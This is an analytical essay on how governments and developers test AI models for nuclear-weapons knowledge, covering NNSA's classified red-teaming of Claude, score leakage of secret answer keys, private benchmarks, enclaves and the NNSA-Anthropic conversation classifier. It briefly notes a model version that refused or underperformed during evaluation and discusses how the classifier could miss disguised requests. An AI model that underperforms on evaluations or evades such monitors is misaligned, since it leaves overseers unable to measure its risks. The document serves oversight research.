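|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 percent | 5 percent | Less than 0.01 percent | About 0.01 percent |
| B | 90 percent | 90 percent | 35 percent | 73 percent |
| C | 40 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 73 percent |

Models A and B get the same score on the public test, although A is useless for completing the whole project and B has about a one-in-three chance of completing it. The public score does put an upper limit on a model's chance of success. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on each of seven necessary steps will get all seven right about 48 percent of the time, so its chance of getting all ten right can be no higher. Because the score sets no lower limit, a developer that wants to know the worst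 case has to assume the model reaches the upper one.

Model C's low score could mislead. C would fail the public test, and it would be little use to a beginner who relied on it for everything. But a government laboratory that had already worked out the seven public steps would find C as useful as B. A model might have this profile if, for example, its training data included a leaked document.

More often, a low score is probably due to how the test was run. Anthropic found that refusals lowered some of Mythos 5.1's biology scores, so it took those results from an earlier version without safeguards, which still occasionally refused or underperformed. Some of its testers also found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that would get useful answers. If people with little nuclear background tested a model's nuclear knowledge, their results would probably understate what a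 specialist could get from it.

Biology also provides some evidence that a high proxy score does not guarantee that experts using the model will avoid critical errors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent on the harmless biology questions, while biologists with doctorates scored 14 percent on a sample of them. In a separate trial, Anthropic had experts use the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and their protocols still contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of 18 possible.

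Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know where to set a pass mark for the proxy questions, though it expected a model that did badly on them to be no help with creative weapons work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about the biological assessment of Anthropic's newest model, asking what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. Checking the proxy against a harder, more realistic trial is more difficult for nuclear testers than for biologists, because the marking guide for a realistic weapons task would itself contain classified information.

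Some conclusions from unclassified tests are still sound. If a model gives practical help with a dangerous task that public sources already cover, that finding is valid without classified information. A developer can also compare two versions of a model on the same questions to see whether its nuclear knowledge is growing, although Anthropic warns that gradual improvement can make it hard to notice when a model crosses an important threshold.

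A low score is also useful evidence if the tester used a version of the model without refusals and put real effort into the questions. It suggests that the model couldn't guide a beginner through a project from start to finish. Developers will get this reassurance less often, since o1 already answered 70 percent of the expert questions in 2024.

Testing with only unclassified material gives the least support to the conclusion that a knowledgeable model is safe because uncleared experts found nothing alarming in its answers. They may have seen something alarming without recognizing it.

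### Whether the secret steps matter much

A developer could reply that the missing steps account for only a small part of the danger. General Groves thought the nuclear material was the hardest part, and a language model cannot supply plutonium. Phillips, the Princeton student, had a design on paper but no nuclear material. On this view, the important tests concern theft, smuggling and sabotage, and a specialist can write many of the questions for them without using Restricted Data.

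The argument works best for radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material does not need a nuclear chain reaction, so secrets about bomb design are irrelevant to it. The expert questions used to test o1 also covered such devices fairly broadly. The argument also works well for a small group with no prospect of getting plutonium or enriched uranium, because a model that knows the last details of weapon design will not help them much without the material.

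Secrets still matter even if nuclear material is the main obstacle, because details of the critical steps in producing it are usually Restricted Data. A country that plans to make its own material needs that information, though a group that plans to steal material may not. The greater the obstacle material presents, the more it matters whether a model can help with those steps, and unclassified tests can examine only part of that.

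The developer's argument is hardest to make about countries for other reasons too. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren worried about medium-sized nations, not amateurs. A government with reactors, money and trained engineers may already have most of what it needs, so the remaining details could save it years. NNSA evidently does not think public knowledge settles the matter, since one of its officials told Axios in 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" in testing what AI models can produce.

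Secret knowledge also includes knowing which public claims are true. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic's reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others kept them in their later work. The same would presumably happen with a nuclear project, and for now such mistakes offer some protection. A later model that could reliably identify the correct claims in a confused literature would be valuable to its users even if every claim was already public. A tester without a clearance could not measure that ability where the literature is wrong.

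Models may also work out things that are not in the published literature. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. This is the company's own claim, and the subject is remote from weapons, but it makes it harder to assume that a model's nuclear knowledge is limited to what has been published.

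Open tests therefore probably cover most of the risk from small groups without nuclear material, but much less of the risk from governments that can make their own. A developer that relies on these tests should state which kind of user it has in mind. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the classified details left out of the tests would help a government.

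## Testing inside classified systems

Scientists with access to Restricted Data can make that judgement, but only if a copy of the model is inside a classified environment. NNSA has published little about how it runs such a test. The most complete official outline is a White House memorandum of October 2024, and the ordinary rules for classified computers cover much of what it leaves out.

### How a classified test runs

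The developer and the agency first need to agree on which version of the model the agency will get, how the agency may use it, and what happens to the copy afterwards. The developer then copies the weights, and the software that runs them, onto computers with no connection to the internet. These computers may be part of a commercial cloud that the government has approved for secret work, or they may belong to a national laboratory.

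Because of this isolation, the copy inside usually cannot search the web or run other programs, as a public chatbot often can, so a test may understate what the public product can do. The test may also overstate the product's abilities if the copy lacks the filters that the developer runs around the public version. Testers need to record which tools and safeguards the model had so that they can compare results.

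A security official must approve a computer for a classification level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and for the kinds of information it will hold before anyone enters classified information into it. Approval for a high level does not automatically cover Restricted Data, so a Top Secret computer at an intelligence agency may not be approved to hold a Secret detail of bomb design. People may also need more than the clearance the Act requires, because the Energy Department divides weapon data into need-to-know groups called Sigmas. One of them, Sigma 20, covers improvised nuclear devices, so even an expert with a Q clearance may not be allowed to see every answer key.

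Cleared specialists write the questions and the rubrics. They know where the public literature has errors or gaps and can target them. The questions themselves often need not be secret, because a tester can ask what any curious outsider might ask and compare the reply with what the government knows to be true.

The memorandum called for both automated evaluations and an interface for experts to question models directly. Specialists write an automated test once, and software runs it on each new model. If the software uses a second AI model to mark long answers, that model has to run inside the classified environment too, because its instructions contain the answer key.

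The computers record every prompt, reply and score, and copies also end up in temporary files, backups and crash reports. The safe practice is to treat all of it as classified at the machine's level until someone reviews it.

Finally, a trained reviewer uses the department's classification guides to review whatever the testers want to send out, removes what has to stay secret and approves the rest for release at a lower level. The developer may get a paragraph, a general rating or a list of topics to watch, but its engineers will rarely get the transcripts.

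### Secrets in a prompt and secrets in training

Most questions in a classified test can be unclassified, but sometimes a tester will want to give the model a secret. For example, she might supply one secret result and ask for the next step, to imitate a government that has already solved part of the problem. The secret goes into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. Reading the prompt does not change the model's weights, so after the session the secret remains in the logs, and in any memory feature or document store connected to the model, but not in the weights. Staff can confirm that the weights are still identical to the developer's original by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files.

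Training a model on secret data is different because it changes the weights. The model may later repeat what it learned or apply it to a new question. Because nobody can reliably remove the secrets, the agency would have to treat the trained copy, and any model derived from it, as no less secret than the training data. The trained copy is also the clearest case for calling a model's weights Restricted Data, since someone put the data there deliberately. The developer's own copy is a separate file, so training inside the classified system does not affect it.

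Secrets can also enter the weights without any secret documents. The 2024 memorandum asked for tests of largely unmodified models and, where appropriate, of models with "fine-tuning or other modifications that could enhance performance". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. If staff fine-tune a model on public textbooks, or only train it to stop refusing, they add no secrets. But if cleared experts mark the model's answers and staff then train it to give more answers like the ones marked correct, the marks would pass on secret knowledge even though the model wrote every answer itself. A careful agency would therefore never release that copy from the classified system.

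A developer should not expect to get the copy of its model back in any of these cases, because storage that has been inside a classified system normally stays there or is destroyed. The developer still has the original, but it needs to know whether the agency will delete the copy, keep it to compare with later versions, or use it for something else.

### The 2024 order to NNSA and its repeal

President Biden's memorandum gave NNSA 120 days to seek the capability to test models with Restricted Data and classified information about threats. NNSA also had to develop the technical and legal means to move models, including proprietary ones, into its facilities quickly. Within 180 days, the Energy Department had to use this capability on a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. It had to complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification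 level.

The department then had to report to the President at least once a year. It had to summarize the findings on every model, state whether corrective action was needed, including to protect Restricted Data under the Act, and comment on whether the test methods were adequate. Agencies also had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

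The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described this as leading nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government. Plans for classified testing of chemical and biological risks were less advanced, as the memorandum asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of NSPM-11 does not instruct NNSA to test models for nuclear risk, and it includes no 30-day limit or yearly report on the subject. It does call for an "AI test range" and standard testing methods, but mainly so that agencies can rely on the AI systems they use, rather than to find out what a model could teach someone building a nuclear weapon.

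NNSA may still be testing models. NSPM-11 does not change agencies' legal powers, so NNSA can continue testing voluntarily. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a similar order. But a voluntary programme is easier to cut when money or staff are short, and outsiders no longer have a public commitment to hold the department to.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

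NNSA had started testing before Biden gave his order. Axios reported in November 2024 that NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April and that a pilot programme would let them test Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. According to a summary of WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the tests took place in Amazon Web Services' Top Secret cloud, where NNSA later tested successive Claude models and gave Anthropic feedback.

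In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the evaluations were continuing. After the first year, the two sides had also begun developing safeguards together, including a classifier for nuclear conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership slightly differently, as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The two aims are compatible, but testing whether Claude is safe for government staff to use would not necessarily show whether it could help a foreign weapons programme.

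These accounts show that cleared government experts questioned several versions of Claude over more than a year. They reveal very little about what the experts asked, how many took part or how well the models did. It is also unclear how much Restricted Data the testers used. In June 2026, NNSA announced another cloud and called it the first with "enterprise authorization" for Secret Restricted Data, so the earlier testers may have had a narrower approval. Or they may have kept the secrets in their heads and on other machines, asked Claude unclassified questions, and worked in the Top Secret cloud in case its replies contained classified information.

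### Whether the work continued after the 2026 dispute

On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to employ nuclear or conventional weapons without human involvement.

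The order affected NNSA's laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the red-teaming.

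The later evidence is mixed:

- In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its new Mythos and Fable models. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cites a source who said that Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government and received approval to deploy Fable. Some official testing had therefore probably continued, but the source did not name NNSA or mention nuclear risk.
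- Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. They must have had access until then, so the February order had not ended all government use.
- In early September the Commerce Secretary said "We trust Anthropic", and the next day a Pentagon official replied that the company was still a "supply chain risk". Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, adds that a judge had struck down one such designation in August while another was still before an appeals court.
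- Anthropic then lost its challenge to the Pentagon's designation, as Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported on September 25.

The Pentagon's label does not directly bind NNSA, because NNSA is part of the Energy Department. NNSA could also argue that examining a model for dangerous knowledge is not "using" it under the February order. NSPM-11 gives some support for such testing. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year and lists "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason for granting one.

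NNSA had a reason to continue testing Claude and a possible legal route for doing so, but there is no clear public evidence that it did. It seems best to treat the testing as established up to August 2025 and unconfirmed since the February 2026 order. NNSA may not have examined the Claude models released in the second half of 2026.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI offers another possible route into a classified environment. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support classified testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these agreements are voluntary. So is the regime for advanced models that an executive order set up on June 2, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims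 to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

CAISI does not control Restricted Data, so it would need NNSA's experts for a serious nuclear test. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in testing under the agreements, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

When the Commerce Department announced the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024, it listed radiological and nuclear security among the taskforce's subjects and the Energy Department among its members. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions only national security concerns in general, so it is less clear how much attention nuclear risk gets now.

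The agreements therefore make it possible for NNSA to test a Google or xAI model against Restricted Data without negotiating separately with each company. They do not show that NNSA has done so, and neither does CAISI's total of more than 40 completed evaluations, because NIST does not say how many were classified or how many concerned nuclear weapons.

### Models at work in the weapons laboratories

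The national laboratories also use commercial models for their own research, which is different from testing them. In August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on a classified network. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages.

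Venado shows that a developer and a weapons laboratory can agree to run a valuable commercial model inside a classified system, which is one of the harder steps in a test. But a scientist who asks a model to help analyse plutonium data wants a useful answer, and has no reason to find out what a hostile beginner could get from the same model or to systematically record its successes and failures. After a year of such use, the laboratory could have a strong impression of the model's abilities without having measured its risk. NNSA says, however, that Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on AI safety in other projects.

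The cloud that NNSA (2026) announced on June 30, 2026, is for similar work. NNSA built it to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites, and lists product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis among its uses. It will also support the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI. NNSA does not list evaluating commercial models as a use.

Such a cloud could still make evaluation easier. Testers could store their questions in one approved place and run them again on each new model. Experts at Sandia and Los Alamos could mark the same answers without travelling. Since the cloud is already approved for Secret Restricted Data, NNSA might not need new approved machines for every test, although it would presumably have to approve each model it brought in.

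Testers using the cloud would still need questions, experts' time and an agreement with the developer. The cloud is approved for Secret information, so a question or rubric containing Top Secret weapon data would have to stay elsewhere. Using it also does not speed up the review of results before they leave the classified system, which could easily take longer than running the test.

NNSA may also train models on its own data. In late 2025 it asked industry about classified environments for developing AI and about preparing data for training, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A model trained on weapons secrets might be very useful to NNSA's scientists, but testing it would reveal little about the risk from the public version.

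### What classified testing costs

Expert review is the hardest part of testing to expand. A government can buy more computers, but it takes years to train someone to know weapon design well enough to judge an unexpected answer, and the same experts are responsible for the American stockpile. Automated tests help because an expert can write a question once and use it for many models. They are weakest when a model gives a kind of answer the rubric does not cover, which is also when an expert is most needed.

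Delay is also a serious problem. The 30-day limit in the 2024 memorandum started only when NNSA had the model at the right classification level, so it did not count the time spent on agreements and transfer. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA's pilot tests of it were due to run until February 2025. By then, anything the testers found in the model would have been available to the public for eight months.

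NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, seems well aware of the difference in pace. According to FedScoop, he said in June 2026 that the government could no longer work with a procurement cycle of five to seven years. Cloud services may shorten the wait for machines, but testers still need time to think. A reasonable compromise is to run a short automated test before release and let experts continue testing afterwards, provided the developer is willing to restrict or withdraw the model if they find a problem. This works much less well for open-weight models.

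The developer also takes a risk with its weights. A classified network is probably safer than most places from outside thieves, but the developer cannot easily check what the agency does with its copy. A commenter on the LessWrong repost of *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* expected at least one agency to "quietly keep a copy for internal use". This is a guess, with no evidence that any agency has done so. But after a public dispute over military uses of Claude, a developer has good reason to want written limits on how an agency may use a test copy and a date by which the agency must destroy it.

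NSPM-11 complicates such terms because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A copy that an agency holds only for testing should fall outside that rule. If the agency starts using the copy for real work, the developer may lose control of it.

Perhaps the greatest drawback is that everyone has to rely on one agency's judgement. NNSA's experts know the secrets, write the questions, mark the answers and advise on what the developer may hear. If they set the threshold for concern too low, they may alarm a company about knowledge that any competent physicist has. If they miss something, hardly anyone else could notice. NNSA's laboratories are also customers of the companies whose models NNSA tests, so NNSA has some interest in staying on good terms with those companies.

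Experts at different laboratories could mark the same answers separately, and a large disagreement between them would be a useful warning. Separate marking would protect against one person's mistake but not against assumptions that the whole weapons community shares. It would take more of the experts' time, but a second opinion seems worthwhile when the result could affect whether a model goes on sale, since the developer cannot check the marks itself.

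## Turning secret findings into safeguards a developer can use

A developer that cannot check an agency's marks would still want to see them so its engineers know which replies to prevent. But a mark can reveal a secret even if nobody writes the secret down.

Suppose an agency holds the secret key to a test of 100 questions, each with one right answer, and tells the developer only the total score. The questions are unclassified, so the developer can also put them to the model and read its answers. Version A of the model scores 61. After retraining, version B gives the same answers except on question 37. If version B scores 62, its answer to question 37 is right. If it scores 60, version A's answer was right, and if it scores 61, both answers are wrong. In each case, an engineer without an access authorization has learned something about the key from two seemingly harmless scores.

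Two real versions of a model usually differ in many answers, so an honest developer is unlikely to learn much about the answer key by accident from comparing their scores. But someone who wanted the key could deliberately change one answer at a time and compare the scores. On a true-or-false test, this would reveal the whole key after about as many scores as there are questions.

Some kinds of score reveal more than others. Log-loss, a common measure, also accounts for how confident a model is in each answer. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single log-loss score can reveal every correct answer if someone chooses the submitted predictions carefully and the score has enough decimal places. This works much like a test with four questions worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, where a total of 11 can only mean that the first,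 second and fourth answers are right. Some of the attacks still work when the scorer adds random noise.

### Coarser grades, fewer scores and rewritten findings

An agency can hide small changes by reporting a grade of low, medium or high. If medium covers scores from 40 to 69, versions A and B get the same grade, and the developer learns nothing about question 37. But the developer also can't see a rise from 41 to 69, which its engineers would want to know about. And a model that moves from 69 to 70 still changes grade, which can reveal as much about one answer as an exact score would. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes the same trade-off in public rankings of machine-learning models, where very precise scores reveal too much and very rough ones are uninformative.

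Coarse grades make a test's answer key harder to recover than exact scores do. The key to 100 questions with four options each contains 200 bits of information, where one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An exact score has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits, while a three-level grade carries at most 1.6. Someone would therefore need at least 31 exact scores or 127 grades to be sure of recovering the whole key. However, a single answer contains only two bits, so coarse grades protect the whole key much better than they protect any one secret in it.

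The agency can also limit how often it gives a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this to stop competitors from tuning their entries to the scoreboard. But if the agency scores only two versions a year, a developer's engineers may wait months to learn whether a fix worked, and the developer may have released several more models by then.

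Blum and Hardt propose a more careful rule. The organizer publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. With a margin of ten points on a 100-point scale, the published score can change only about ten times, however many entries the competitor submits. They designed the rule to keep rankings accurate, but it also limits what competitors can learn about the answers.

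The rule suits a competition, where only the best result matters. A developer trying to make its model less dangerous needs to know when the score falls, and the agency must also warn it if the score rises again. Once the published score can move both ways, there is no longer a fixed limit on how often it can change.

Instead of reporting marks, the agency can also describe its findings at a lower classification level. It might tell the developer that a model gives too much help with a certain topic, without identifying the replies that caused concern. The developer then cannot separate the dangerous replies from the harmless ones, so it may have to block the topic broadly and turn away some students and reactor engineers. The description also reveals a little about what the agency considers sensitive. Still, this seems the most useful of the remedies, because the developer mainly needs to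 know what to prevent, and it can learn that without being told whether the model was right.

### Private benchmarks

A developer might also grade its own model without seeing the answer key. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing a test's questions in plain words and its answers as hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a formula computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. The developer hashes its model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash, much as a website can check a password without storing it.

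Under Bricman's proposal, several experts write questions, hash their answers, and send both to an organizer. The organizer sends each expert the others' questions, collects a second set of hashed answers, and keeps only the questions that enough experts answered the same way. This lets the organizer check the answer key for disagreements without being able to read it.

The main weakness, as Bricman acknowledges, is that anyone can hash guesses until one matches. He suggests a deliberately slow formula that allows about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, cracking a question with four options takes at most four minutes, a three-digit number 15 hours, and a name from a list of 10,000 a week. Someone with 100 cores could get through the 10,000 names in under two hours. A language model can also suggest which guesses to try first, so even one that usually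 gets a question wrong could help someone find the answer.

This method seems poorly suited to nuclear questions. Changing one character in an answer changes the whole hash, so the method cannot grade explanations, which people word in different ways. Numerical answers avoid that problem but are often easy to guess. If the answers are Restricted Data, publishing their hashes also raises a legal problem, because a hash lets anyone confirm a correct guess, and the no-comment rule forbids cleared experts from giving that kind of confirmation.

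Publishing the questions is risky because it draws attention to the topics that worry experts. Bricman considers mixing in unimportant questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90 percent and still miss every question that matters. A developer that marks its own model can also lie about the result.

If the questions have to stay private too, a trusted third party could hold both sides' secrets. It would take the weights from the developer and the test from the evaluator, run the test, report the score and delete everything. Alternatively, its inspector could work inside the developer's data centre, which would avoid moving a very large model. Both sides would have to trust the third party to guard and delete the material. If the test contained Restricted Data, the third party would also need cleared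 staff and a classified environment, so it would probably be a national laboratory or another Energy Department contractor.

Engineers have tried to replace some of this trust with secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory and produces a signed record of the software it is running. Each side checks the record before sending its secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The partners used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions as stand-ins for secret material, and the evaluation took less than two hours.

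That trial did not keep everything secret. Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, but not its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, but not its weights. It also criticizes many other proposals for private audits because they protect the model's owner but let the owner see the evaluator's test.

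In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered nuclear hazards among many other subjects. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, held the keys to decrypt the questions and replies, and judged the replies themselves.

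This is probably the closest anyone has come publicly to the kind of test a nuclear agency would want, but it still required a good deal of trust. An enclave protects its users only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider do not collude against them. In this pilot, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's record. Some of Google's code also could not be inspected, because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limitations, but an agency guarding weapons secrets might not.

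An enclave also cannot hide the result from its intended recipient. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special hardware could guarantee that each side learns only the final result, but the final result itself gave away question 37. Hiding the questions helps, because a developer that has seen neither question 37 nor the model's reply learns from a score of 62 only that something has improved, but its engineers then know too little to fix anything.

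NNSA might get the most from an enclave by sending in unclassified questions and having cleared experts grade the replies elsewhere. NNSA would not need a copy of the model's weights, and the developer would not see the questions. Some replies might contain Restricted Data, so officials would first have to decide whether to allow this work in a commercial enclave.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

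On August 21, 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier they had built to label whole conversations as concerning or harmless. This let them use secret knowledge without grading the model's answers for the developer.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA used what its staff had learned to write a list of risk indicators to help separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it. The list was probably controlled but not classified, since Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned it into software and the company planned to share its approach with competitors.

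Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter. The company found the technical work easier than getting a security agency and a private firm to work together. NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could simply share real examples for a test. Anthropic instead took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300.

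Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. This limits what NNSA discloses, because the label "concerning" is a judgement about what a user seems to want and does not confirm that any technical statement is true. Someone with enough labels could still infer roughly what NNSA considers concerning, which is a good reason to keep the list and the test prompts private.

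Anthropic then began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. Real conversations were more varied than the artificial prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless.

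The classifier also caught some deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fairer test than one written by the classifier's builders, but Anthropic does not say how many such prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any.

### What the figures imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios misreported the errors as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.

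There were no false alarms, so every error was a miss. The misses made up 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning.

If the percentages cover the whole set, the smallest set that fits both them and FedScoop's total of more than 300 prompts has between 312 and 320 prompts, including 12 misses and roughly 80 to 90 harmless prompts. Finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is good, but at the 95 percent confidence level the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent.

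Even a rate of 3.7 percent could be a serious problem where concerning conversations are rare, as Anthropic says nuclear conversations are. If ten out of 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear topics were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the detection rate in the test. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are concerning |
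|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | About 3,700 | 1 in 390 |
| 1 percent | About 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1 percent | About 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01 percent | About 10 | 1 in 2 |

The first row shows the worst case consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower. But to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. The company wrote that its results suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A sample of about 80 is too small to support that conclusion, and the false alarms in conversations about the Middle East show that the rate in real use is not zero.

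The harm from false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only sends a conversation to the summarizing tool, a few thousand false alarms use some computing power and perhaps reduce some users' privacy. The same number would be hard to defend if each flag blocked the conversation or suspended the account.

Overall accuracy is even less useful for predicting performance in real use, because it depends on the mix of prompts. Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, compared with one conversation in 10,000 in the example above. In that example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate.

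The detection rate is also uncertain. With 12 misses among about 230 concerning prompts, the true rate for prompts of this kind could be from about 91 to 97 percent. It could be lower for people who try to hide what they want, since Anthropic says its artificial prompts were clear examples. Repeated refinement may also have inflated the measured rate. According to Axios, Anthropic used the prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If some of the same prompts served both purposes, the measured rate is probably too high.

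### Critics of the classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticized the project in WIRED's article on the partnership. According to the institute's notice of the article, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

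Her argument is strong as a criticism of the red-teaming. Experts could question a model at length and find nothing alarming because it had never learned anything alarming. That result would not show that they had asked the right questions, or that the same safeguards would be enough for a model with more knowledge. Since the red-teaming informed NNSA's indicators, the indicators may also miss signs that would appear only with a more capable model.

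She is less convincing about the classifier. It labels what a user is trying to do, and someone who seeks a weapon design is worth noticing even if the model doesn't know one. Her argument also assumes that the training data contains no secrets, but it may include leaked ones. Even without them, a model might work out a sensitive detail from public facts, as Howard Morland did.

Other specialists doubt that knowledge is the main problem. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that a non-state group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from already public information, and that getting the nuclear material is generally considered the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) agrees and suggests it may be better to focus on security at nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. The Forum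 is an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it paid for the workshops behind both publications. Its members have an interest in the conclusion that others should do most of the work, but the argument is reasonable, and Lackner previously worked on nuclear security at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Lackner and Kara worry most about models that combine scattered public documents to help an attacker choose a nuclear site and plan a theft or sabotage. If they are right, the classifier may be screening for the wrong conversations. NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, and the classifier is supposed to leave discussions of nuclear energy alone. An attacker asking about a power station's layout might never mention weapons, so the classifier could easily miss the conversation.

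Anthropic justifies the classifier by arguing that a private company cannot judge nuclear risk alone, and that a model without good safeguards will either refuse legitimate coursework or help the wrong people. The arrangement lets NNSA use some of its secret knowledge in a commercial product without declassifying anything. These arguments are sound and justify running the classifier as one inexpensive safeguard among several. They don't show that Claude is safe. The published figures don't either, because they measure how well the classifier sorts prompts, not what the model can explain.

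### Whether other developers have adopted the method

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Anthropic had told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its red-teaming findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

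No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the method. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 publication mentions classifiers as a safeguard that companies could apply and links to Anthropic's account, but does not report that any other member has one. This is only weak evidence that none does, because a company could have adopted the classifier without announcing it. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publishing on this subject can itself be hazardous, and says the Forum will release material only after experts have reviewed it.

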